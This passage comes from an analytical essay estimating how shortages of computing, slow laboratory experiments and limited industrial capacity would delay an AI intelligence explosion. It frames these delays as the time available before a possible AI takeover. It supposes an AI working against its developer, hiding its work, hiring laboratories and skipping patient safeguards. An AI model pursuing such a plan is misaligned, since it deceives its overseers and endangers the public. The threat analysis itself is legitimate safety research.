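With a ceiling of 5.7 instead of 32, every time in the table is about 5.7 times as long. In the middle column, the pace ceiling and diminishing returns together make the largest gain practically unreachable, but a tenfold gain still arrives within a season. In the right-hand column, the same ceiling causes little delay. A critic who argues that scarce computing will hold AI back therefore needs evidence that small experiments will remain a poor guide to large models.

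### Davidson's estimate of 10–40%

Davidson also argues that sceptics stretch economists' estimates far beyond the range of the data, and that these estimates account for extra workers but not for more capable or faster ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best instead of its median. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, better researchers would speed up progress a lot even within the range of human ability.

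The production function also treats research as limited by its scarcest input. Davidson thinks there may be several routes to much better AI, and that a shortage of computing would have to block all of them to block progress. Researchers could extrapolate from small experiments, design experiments better, improve the software that surrounds a model and helps it use tools, or have AI systems generate training data for their successors. This is a fair objection to applying one elasticity to the whole field, but he does not show that any single route would lead to much better AI by itself.

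He also thinks the implied ceilings are too low. A maximum pace below 10 times today's seems implausible to him, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, given what AI researchers have told him they could do with unlimited expert help. He therefore puts r between −0.2 and 0. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low maximum, and no measurement rules this out.

Overall, he estimates a 10–40% chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks. He defines the explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware. He calls the numbers very tentative.

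Davidson is asking whether AI could fit a decade of software progress into one year, since a 100,000-fold gain takes about ten and a half years at a tripling per year. The remaining 60–90% includes futures in which the same gain takes eighteen months. With a ceiling of 5.7 and experiments that grow with efficiency, it takes about 22 months, which is too slow to meet his definition but would still leave defenders very little time. The 60–90% is therefore the chance that progress is slower than his threshold, not the chance that a shortage of computing keeps AI weak.

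### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, examine the feedback loop more directly. They call it *self-sustaining acceleration* when AI systems are enough to keep AI progress speeding up without any growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs. Each trip round the loop then has to return more than the last one did. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

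- how much algorithmic efficiency rises, in per cent, for each 1% of additional research effort over time;
- how much AI capability rises when algorithms become more efficient;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.

They set the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the second they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the score, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency. The third number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

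They then compare this threshold with recent experience at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

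By this calculation, AI progress has not yet become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would widen the gap. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the latest points to be worth more than the early ones.

The threshold is uncertain too. Some estimates of efficiency growth are as high as tenfold a year. At that rate, with research inputs still tripling, the threshold falls to about 7%, and an effect of 9% would exceed it. But research inputs could plausibly have grown faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

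Failing the test means only that progress slows as ideas get harder to find, so the result is about how long the delay lasts. The result also applies only at one moment, because all three numbers can change as AI improves.

### Spurts that end at a bottleneck

Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help more with some parts of AI development than with others, and that this will produce temporary spurts. Suppose building a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the computing needed for that process, the total falls by only half. Efficiency doubles, perhaps very quickly, and then stalls until someone improves the other process. Some processes also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

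METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Spending on human labour kept producing improvements for longer. This is direct evidence that current agents run out of easy improvements. More capable agents might find others, so the plateau may be a delay rather than a lasting limit.

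A spurt can look like the start of an explosion, and observers can't tell from its speed alone how far it will go. Like any other ceiling, the end of a spurt protects people only if AI is still below the threshold for takeover.

Cunningham and colleagues also give an example in which a shortage of computing does limit the level of capability. They suppose that algorithmic improvements help only if a company has enough training computing to use them. In their extreme case, capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic quality and T is training computing. With T at 10, raising A from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100, and raising A further has no effect. The maximum capability is T², so doubling training computing quadruples that maximum.

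If AI works like this, a software intelligence explosion would stop at a fixed level until someone bought more chips. The Gundlach study gives this idea some support, finding that most past algorithmic gains depended on scale. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this happened because companies expected to have more computing each year and looked for algorithms that would use it well. With fixed computing, companies would have reason to look for algorithms that make the most of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The limit would then apply to a particular family of algorithms, and researchers could get past it by finding another.

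### Acceleration in 49% of simulations

Tadepalli's result is less settled than that of Cunningham and colleagues. In his model, an explosion requires AI to do a growing share of research tasks (capability) and, at the same time, to produce more research per chip on the tasks it can already do (efficiency). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, companies spread the same chips over more tasks.

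He divides the growth of each kind of progress by the growth in research effort. A ratio above 1 means that progress is fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. For efficiency, he divides annual growth of 0.92 by growth in research staff of 0.86, both in logarithmic units, and gets 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the length of the longest tasks that AI systems complete half the time. He estimates that each doubling of this length automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. From this he gets a ratio of 3.45, after removing the contribution of growing computing.

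Both estimates exceed 1 but are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli therefore ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from its plausible range, and 49% of them produced an explosion. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. Efficiency accounts for most of the uncertainty that measuring a single input could remove. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

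Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing used for experiments. Its chips only run AI researchers, who never wait for a test to finish. The 49% is therefore not evidence that AI would overcome a shortage of experiments. If the model made experiments essential to research and fixed their supply, the figure would probably be lower. The model also leaves out full automation and AI with better research judgement than any human, and including these could raise the figure.

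For years, growth just above the threshold for an explosion could look much like growth just below it. In the model's long run, a tenfold increase in cumulative research raises the growth rate by about 17% if the ratio is 1.07. It lowers the growth rate by about 2% if the ratio is 0.99, the median of the simulations for whichever kind of progress is slower. Missing the threshold only delays progress, because the model's equation puts no ceiling on the level it can reach.

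### Experiments that have to wait for one another

More chips and researchers help only if they can work at the same time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds this limit to the usual account, which includes only the difficulty of ideas and the response to extra effort.

Training a model takes many steps, each starting from the result of the one before. Extra chips let a company train more models at once, but beyond some point they do not make a single run much shorter. If a useful run takes a week and the design of each run depends on the last result, a company can complete only 52 rounds a year, however many AI researchers it employs. It cannot avoid the wait by training every possible model at once, because a 10-trillion-parameter model would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter could take only two values.

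The researchers also have to coordinate. A million AI researchers are much less useful if most of them try the same thing or ignore one another's results. AI systems have some advantages here because copies can start with identical knowledge and read each other's records immediately. Replacing people with AI could therefore bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, but that number would still be finite.

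This limit caps the pace of research, but research can raise it. Faster chips shorten each run, and better simulations replace some rounds of experiments. If these improvements keep up with the growth in the number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts of an explosion hold. If they come more slowly, the explosion takes longer, or research settles at a higher but steady growth rate. Nobody has yet estimated which outcome is most likely. One way to find out would be to give increasing numbers of AI agents the same problem and deadline, and measure how much the extra agents add.

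### When revenue buys more computing

Holding the stock of chips fixed is a useful simplification for the first months, but a company with much better AI can sell its services and buy more chips with the revenue. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this reinvestment in a model of the whole economy. In the model, advances in one field of research make other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

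In a simple simulation that they fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. Here, "singularity" is a mathematical term for growth that accelerates without limit, so the six years indicate a rapid takeoff rather than a literal endpoint. They find that bottlenecks don't change the outcome if AI takes over more tasks quickly enough. A critic could reasonably dispute that condition, since it assumes much of what the critic doubts.

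Cunningham and colleagues note that the loop already operates within single companies, which can afford more chips and data as their AI improves. It therefore does not need to wait for the whole economy to grow. Investors speed it up by paying for chips before the revenue arrives, though they can stop if their expectations change.

Growth in computing can greatly shorten the delay in the harshest case in the table above, in which useful experiments stay fixed and a 100,000-fold gain takes 2,800 years. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a company's computing grew at that rate and it used the increase to run more experiments rather than larger ones, the same gain would take about seven years, and a hundredfold gain would take about 15 months instead of 2.8 years. If the company also had to enlarge every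 experiment 3.3-fold a year, it could run no extra experiments, and the longer times would still apply.

For most purposes, a shortage of computing delays AI only until someone builds and pays for more chips. An AI working against its developer benefits from those chips only while the developer still trusts it, unless it can obtain computing elsewhere.

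## Estimating the delay when experiments must run in laboratories or clinics

With enough money, a company can double its chips and run twice as many software experiments. It can also double its laboratories, but that won't make a cell culture grow any faster. An estimate of the delay in biology or medicine therefore has to separate the work that extra intelligence or equipment speeds up from the work that takes the same time regardless.

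### Splitting a project into its parts

Let H be the time that goes into thinking, which includes planning, design and analysis. Let P be the laboratory work whose parts don't depend on one another, and C the time for steps that must follow one another. If an AI thinks s times as fast as the people it replaces, and n laboratories share the independent work, the project takes

T = H/s + P/n + C

Suppose a search for a useful enzyme takes six years. The researchers spend one year thinking and four years on tests that don't depend on each other's results, but that their only laboratory must run one after another. The last year goes into ten rounds of tests, each designed from the results of the round before. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast and has 20 laboratories would need about four days for the thinking and ten weeks for the independent tests, but still a year for the ten rounds. The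 project would take a little over 14 months, about a fifth of the original time. Another 20 laboratories would save only five more weeks.

How long past laboratory projects took can mislead, because much of that time was not spent waiting for experiments. According to Fortune (2026), two American research organisations, the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, are using AI agents for analysis, annotation and coordination, tasks that can stretch research into years. A critic who counts all those years as experiment time will overestimate C.

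C is the number of dependent rounds multiplied by the length of a round, so an AI that chooses better experiments can shorten C by needing fewer rounds. It can also replace some rounds with simulations that use a verified model, and skip others when it can infer the answer from existing data.

### Amdahl's law and a ten-year drug

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. Amdahl's law applies equally to research. If an AI speeds up a fraction p of a project by a factor s, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

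S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and seven of those years are trials that nobody can shorten. Then p, the share of the work that AI can speed up, is 0.3. An AI that does that share ten times as fast speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.37. With unlimited intelligence, the factor is 1/0.7, or 1.43, and the drug still takes seven years.

Real development times lead to a similar estimate. BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, reported in 2021 that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from their first human trial to approval. Phase 1, which mainly tests safety in a small group, took 2.3 years. Phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works, took 3.6 years. Phase 3, a larger comparison, took 3.3 years, and regulatory review took 1.3. Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated in 2010 that the work before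 human trials takes about 5.5 years. If an AI eliminated those 5.5 years, a 16-year project would take 10.5 years and be 1.52 times as fast. Even that estimate is generous, because part of the early work consists of experiments on cells and animals.

### Overlapping trials, early signs and fewer failures

The seven years in the example could be shortened, although the calculation treats them as fixed. Suppose they consist of a one-year phase 1, a two-year phase 2, a three-year phase 3 and a one-year review. A company could start phase 3 halfway through phase 2, and the regulator could begin its review half a year before phase 3 ends. Researchers might also find an early sign of success, such as a substance in the blood that reliably predicts survival. If so, phases 2 and 3 might each take one year.

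| Assumption | Years to approval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year project as it stands | 10 | 1 |
| Thinking takes no time | 7 | 1.43 |
| Thinking takes no time and the phases overlap | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Thinking takes no time and there is an early sign of success | 4 | 2.5 |
| All three | 3 | 3.3 |

Both shortcuts carry risks. Overlapping phases expose more patients to a drug that may not work. An early sign is useful only if it predicts the outcome, and researchers can usually confirm that only by following patients until the outcome occurs.

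The table leaves out failed candidates, which can add more time than anything in it. BIO found that only about 8% of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach approval. Suppose the chance is 10%, each failure is discovered after three years, and a company tests one candidate at a time. On average, nine candidates fail before one succeeds, so the trials take 34 years. If an AI chose candidates well enough to raise the chance to 50%, the average would fall to ten years. A richer company could test ten candidates at once and have a 65% chance of at least one success within seven years, even if each had only a 10% chance.

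Some evidence suggests that AI already helps to choose drug candidates. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80–90% of molecules from AI-focused drug companies had succeeded in phase 1, compared with BIO's average of 52%. In phase 2, where most drugs fail, the figure was about 40%, compared with BIO's 29%, but it came from only ten molecules, too few to show that AI has improved the success rate.

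### Amodei's compressed century

In 2024, Dario Amodei, who worked in biology before he became chief executive of Anthropic, published the best-known estimate of the overall delay in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can direct people and control laboratory equipment. He largely accepts Kelly's point about cell metabolism and adds that many experiments have to run in sequence, so a large project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

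He nevertheless expects such an AI to fit the next 50–100 years of progress in biology into 5–10 years. He argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in the field, and that more talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most importantly for the delay, he thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so an AI could pursue many at once.

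This argument from experience is plausible, but it doesn't measure anything. The same people may make repeated discoveries partly because they have the best-equipped laboratories. And some of the 25 years before CRISPR gene editing went into collecting the viral DNA sequences that revealed what the system was for. An AI in 1990 would have had to wait for those sequences or collect them itself.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5–10 years, yet very sceptical of 100 years in one. These views are consistent only if the delay is mostly a fixed wait. At a constant tenfold speed-up, 1,000 years of progress would take a century. But if the longest chain of dependent experiments takes five years and everything else runs in parallel, 100 and 1,000 years of progress could arrive at about the same time. The delay in a takeover scenario therefore depends on how many rounds of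 dependent experiments the plan requires, which may have little to do with how advanced the technology looks.

The length of a round matters just as much. Amodei says that work on cells and chemical reactions can take days or weeks, animal experiments months or more, and human experiments years or even decades. The figures below are examples from those ranges.

| One round | 5 rounds | 20 rounds |
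|---|---|---|
| Chemical reaction, 3 days | 15 days | 2 months |
| Cell culture, 3 weeks | 15 weeks | 14 months |
| Animal experiment, 6 months | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| Human trial, 3 years | 15 years | 60 years |

A compression to 5–10 years leaves time for many rounds of experiments on cells but very few on people. Amodei responds that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so detecting their small benefit takes large studies. Drugs with large effects go faster, as the COVID-19 vaccines did, and he thinks that about a year per drug and a few tries would be enough. Ageing is the hardest case for him. He expects AI to help double the human lifespan, but concedes that nobody may be able to tell within 5–10 years whether it has worked.

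### What AI has done for drugs and proteins

Amodei counts his 5–10 years from the arrival of what he calls "powerful AI", which he thought could come as early as 2026. Results from 2025 and 2026 therefore can't confirm or refute his estimate, but they can show which parts of a project AI already shortens.

Insilico Medicine developed the drug rentosertib to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company used AI to choose both the protein that the drug blocks and the molecule, and says it went from that choice to a phase 1 trial in under 30 months. In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, the volume of air that patients could breathe out rose by 98 millilitres in the group taking the largest single dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. This is encouraging, but each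 group had fewer than 20 patients, so the trial doesn't establish that the drug works.

The timing fits Amdahl's law well. If the early work usually takes 5.5 years, Insilico saved about three years. But by the time the results appeared, more than three years had passed since the phase 1 trial began, and larger trials were still to come. Saving three years in a 16-year project makes it about 1.2 times as fast.

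AI can also reduce the number of designs that a laboratory has to test. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports the company's figures for proteins meant to attach to a target called RBX1. Of the designs by Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, 40% worked, compared with 3.7% of those that people had entered in an earlier competition. At these rates, a laboratory needs to test an average of 2.5 designs to find one that works, instead of 27. The comparison is rough because the two sets of designs come from separate tests. The time saved is also proportionally much smaller, since a laboratory can test 27 proteins in parallel. And a protein that attaches to its target still has to go through animal and human trials before it becomes a medicine. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude accelerates protein design* that checking results is more complex and expensive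 in the life sciences than in fields such as mathematics.

### How much automated laboratories help

Automated laboratories can run far more tests per round. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment to lower the cost of making proteins using cell machinery outside living cells. GPT-5 chose the tests and Ginkgo's robots ran them. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, or about 6,000 per round, and the experiment reduced the cost by 40%. The reduction was for a single test protein, and people still prepared and loaded the materials.

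Higher throughput alone can't eliminate the wait. Suppose a laboratory is looking for one design among a billion, and each test can rule out a whole group of designs. With 10 tests per round, it can narrow the search to a tenth of the remaining designs each time, so it needs nine rounds. With 1,000 tests per round it needs three, and with a million it needs two. The first hundredfold increase in throughput saves six rounds, but the next thousandfold increase saves only one. Real biological designs rarely divide so neatly, and a badly chosen set of tests may rule out very little.

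Robots also can't yet do everything a laboratory needs. The biochemical engineer Yuval Elani told CNN, in a report published by Scripps News as *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that biology requires fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively. He doesn't think automation is close to managing them. If he is right, an AI would still need people to do much of the experimental work, although it could hire them.

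### The enzyme discovery of September 2026

A recent biological discovery shows how quickly AI can search existing data and how much work then remains. Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists chose to look at reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Claude then searched 1.9 billion groups of related proteins, as Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*.

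About 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes, and selected 20 for closer study. One copy noticed a CRISPR-like repeating stretch of DNA beside one of the genes. An expert would have needed weeks or months for this work, according to the company's figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. If that means three weeks to three months, the search was roughly 25 to 100 times as fast.

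The laboratory work did not speed up comparably. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's team first reanalysed data from an experiment other scientists published in 2022 and found that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules. The team then put the repeats into the bacterium *E. coli* and saw such molecules again. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does. Human scientists carried out all the experiments, and more experiments will be needed to find out whether the system can edit genes.

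Days after the announcement, The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported an objection from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen. He said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched their work. By his account in The Insider (2026), a Russian news site, he first found these enzymes in 2022, and his group used the same published experiment to identify the associated RNA more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude.

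Mestre told CNN that he can't prove Anthropic took his work. He thinks it is more likely that human knowledge and direction played a larger part in the search than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that the company used his unpublished research. A Stanford team independently described a similar but distinct system, which makes it more plausible that several groups could reach such a result separately.

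It is therefore still unclear how much the finding owes to the Copenhagen group. The finding clearly depends on older public work, including the DNA databases and the 2022 experiment. Earlier studies had also identified the enzyme itself, which Anthropic acknowledged, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

The ratio of four years to 21 hours, about 1,700, is a misleading measure of the speed-up because the Copenhagen group did more in those years than search a database, and Anthropic's 21 hours exclude its own experiments. If information from Mestre's drafts reached the model, the 21 hours also leave out some of the thinking behind the result. If it didn't, the episode is good evidence that AI can shorten H by a large factor when the data already exist. In both cases, C remained after the search ended.

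### The trial with laboratory novices

An AI without robots could try to get people to do its experiments. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI advice helps people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 153 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory, attempting tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

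The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few successes, the trial could not detect even a fairly large effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

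Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks, using a model they chose after the trial, and estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier, and slightly more of them reached nearly every intermediate step. They had more trouble assembling DNA, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

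This is reasonable evidence that advice from mid-2025 models did not quickly turn novices into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence about newer models, which may make fewer mistakes, or about experienced technicians, who can recognise a mistake and know what to ask next. The AI in the mail-order scenario avoids the problem by paying professional laboratories. The trial also gave participants the equipment and materials, which a real project would have to obtain.

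### From laboratory delays to limits on power

The evidence supports a delay. AI has shortened searches from weeks to hours and sped up early drug design, but experiments on cells and patients still run at close to their old speed. The remaining wait ranges from days to decades, depending on how long each round of experiments takes and how many rounds a project needs that each depend on the last.

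None of these results measures the most that an AI could eventually achieve. Most of Hong's participants did not succeed within eight weeks, but some might have in sixteen. Rentosertib's slow progress through trials is not evidence about whether better drugs are possible. To argue that these bottlenecks cap AI power, a critic would need different evidence, such as a field in which further rounds of well-designed experiments had stopped yielding advances.

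Drug development may also be a poor guide to how long experiments would delay an AI takeover. Much of a drug's timetable exists to protect patients and satisfy regulators. An AI that didn't care about either could skip those steps, though it would still have to wait for cells to grow. If it had to work in secret, it might wait longer than an ordinary company, because it could not openly hire laboratories or recruit volunteers. Laboratory experiments would not delay a plan that relies only on technology that already works.

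## Estimating the delay when factories, energy and money are short

An AI may know how to build everything its plan requires but have too few factories to build it, or too little money to pay someone else to. This shortage differs from a slow cell culture because it shrinks as the AI works on it. Factories make the machines that equip other factories, robots can assemble more robots, and a company can spend its profits on expansion, so an actor with more capacity can add more each year.

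### Counting the doublings

Growth of this kind has a *doubling time*, the time a growing quantity takes to double. If the doubling time stays constant, then

delay = log2(target / starting stock) × doubling time

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the starting stock and the target. An AI with one ten-thousandth of the industrial capacity it needs must double that capacity about 13.3 times. If each doubling takes a year, it reaches the target in about 13 years.

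| Starting stock as a share of the target | Doublings needed | Delay at 6 months each | Delay at 1 year each | Delay at 6 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 3.3 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 20 years |
| One hundredth | 6.6 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 40 years |
| One ten-thousandth | 13.3 | 6.6 years | 13.3 years | 80 years |
| One millionth | 19.9 | 10 years | 19.9 years | 120 years |

An AI that starts with a hundredth of the assets needs only 6.6 more doublings, but a doubling time six times as long makes every delay six times as long. Showing that an AI's assets would double slowly is therefore a much stronger criticism than pointing out how few it starts with.

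The formula works for money too. An AI that has $1 million and needs $10 billion is also 13.3 doublings short, though investors may supply the money sooner.

The formula assumes a fixed target. If the AI has to outproduce the rest of the world, which is also growing, the delay depends on how much faster the AI grows. If the AI's capacity doubles every year and the rest of the world's doubles every two years, the AI gains one doubling every two years, so making up the 13.3 doublings takes about 27 years. If both double at the same speed, the AI never catches up. The shortage then caps its power relative to everyone else, even though its own capacity keeps growing.

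### Why a small producer learns slowly

Producers usually improve with practice, which shortens the doubling time. Suppose the AI's doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three 18 months, the next three nine months, and the next three four and a half months. The remaining 1.3 doublings take about a month, for a total of about 5.7 years instead of 13.

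A small producer would probably not learn that fast. An *experience curve* relates a product's cost to the total amount ever produced. If other firms have already produced 10,000 times as much as the AI, they have made the easy improvements, and the machines that the AI buys already include them. The AI's own 13 doublings then only about double the industry's total production. That is too little to halve the doubling time even once, so the delay stays close to 13 years.

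The AI could do better if it learned more than people do from each machine it built, or if it invented a production method so different that it started a new experience curve.

### Forethought's estimates

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates how fast physical production could grow once AI can do all cognitive work. In the first stage, people still do the physical labour, but AI watches through cameras and microphones and tells them what to do. The note estimates that workers would become about twice as productive and that better-run firms would produce three times as much. Office workers moving to manual jobs would double the workforce. These gains multiply to a one-off increase of about tenfold. In the example above, an AI that got the full increase would need ten more doublings instead of 13.3.

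Tenfold is probably too high. Doubling the number of workers does not double output unless they also have more machines and materials. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, also expects much less from better management. His *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026) reports that plants at the 90th percentile get about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. He attributes only about a third of the spread between good and poor plants to things AI could plausibly fix.

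In the second stage, robots replace human workers and build more robots. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought estimates that with today's machinery and abundant AI labour, the first doubling would take about a year, but the appendix supporting this figure ends with an estimate of "a few years". At three years per doubling, the AI in the example would need 40 years instead of 13.

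Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. They base this range on other industries, where production has to double between 0.2 times (computer chips) and ten times to halve the cost. Their only figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide its raw data. The example would take about two years if the AI's doubling time halved after every doubling, and about eight years if it halved after every five doublings.

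Davidson and Hadshar estimate the eventual speed limit by comparing robots with animals. In ideal conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so they suggest that robots might one day double in days or weeks. Machines might do better than this, because flies did not evolve to multiply as fast as physics allows. They might also do worse, because a fly grows on food that other organisms have already made, while a self-copying industry would have to mine and refine its own materials.

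They also calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10^14 humanoid robots, about a billion times as many as people have built so far. With that much growth, learning could bring the doubling time below a day. Factories and power stations have much less room to grow. Forethought estimates that world energy use could increase 1,000 to 10,000 times. If the doubling time halves with every three doublings, growth of that size shortens it from a year to between two and five weeks. This is still extremely fast, but industry reaches that speed only after growing a thousandfold.

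### Two methods behind the one-year figure

The first method compares the value of a factory with what it produces. If a $1 billion factory makes $1 billion worth of new equipment a year, it can copy itself in a year. At half that output, it needs two years. (The formula in the note's table is upside down, but the worked example is correct.) For American manufacturing in 2022, the note gives $2.6 billion of value added (sales minus the cost of purchased materials and services) and $5.4 billion of physical capital.

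Both figures, 5.4 for the stock and 2.6 for value added, must be in trillions of dollars. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025) gives value added of $2.6845 trillion for that year, and Thomas's *Annual Report on the U.S. Manufacturing Economy* gives $2.9 trillion for 2025. The stock cannot have been worth only $5.4 billion, because American companies spent $124 billion on factory buildings in 2022, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* (2026). A stock of $5.4 trillion is plausible, because the Bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) puts all private non-residential fixed assets at $33.7 trillion. The error doesn't affect the result, since 5.4 divided by 2.6 is about two in either unit.

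The data give a doubling time of two years, and the reduction to one year depends on assumptions that don't come from measurements. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that AI management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of replacing human labour. The method also treats everything manufacturers produce as equipment for new factories, when much of it is food, medicine and other consumer goods. However, it ignores compounding. If every new machine starts producing immediately, a stock that yields 48% of its own value each year doubles in about 1.4 years, not two.

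The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive per hour as the average worker would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in about five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one or two years because somebody has to build the factories that make the robots, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the human planners and engineers.

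This second method is weaker, and they give it less weight. It values a robot at the wage of a human worker, but that wage reflects a scarcity of workers. When robots are plentiful and machine tools are not, an additional robot is worth much less. For example, Binder assumes a cheaper robot that pays for itself in six weeks, yet he finds that the economy takes about a year to double, because robots are only a small part of what it has to copy.

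### Copying a whole supply chain

Binder bases his estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) on government tables that record what each American industry buys from every other. Steel requires ore, coal and electricity, machines require steel, and power stations require machines. He adds the equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out. He then calculates the fastest growth that all the industries can sustain together if they reinvest everything and robots do all the work. With allowances for poorer ores and construction time, he estimates that the economy would double in nine to 14 months, or in 1.2 to 2.2 years if people consume part of the output.

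This supports a doubling time of about a year much better than either of Forethought's methods does, because it includes mines and power stations as well as factories. But the two estimates are not fully independent, because Binder helped suggest the first method to Davidson and Hadshar, and Davidson commented on Binder's work.

The one-year figure also describes an economy already organized for growth, whereas today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) therefore models the transition. It uses energy output as the best single measure of progress because everything needs energy and the number of power stations is slow to grow. With realistic construction times and rates of saving, energy output takes four to five years to double for the first time. In one typical case, the first doubling takes 4.3 years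 and the second takes 2.3.

In a simpler version of the model, investors build a fully automated sector beside the existing economy. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of national output in that sector each year, and in about 12 years if they invest only 0.1%. The larger investment is 130 times the smaller, a difference of about seven doublings. Investing the smaller amount adds about seven years, as the delay formula predicts for a doubling time near one year.

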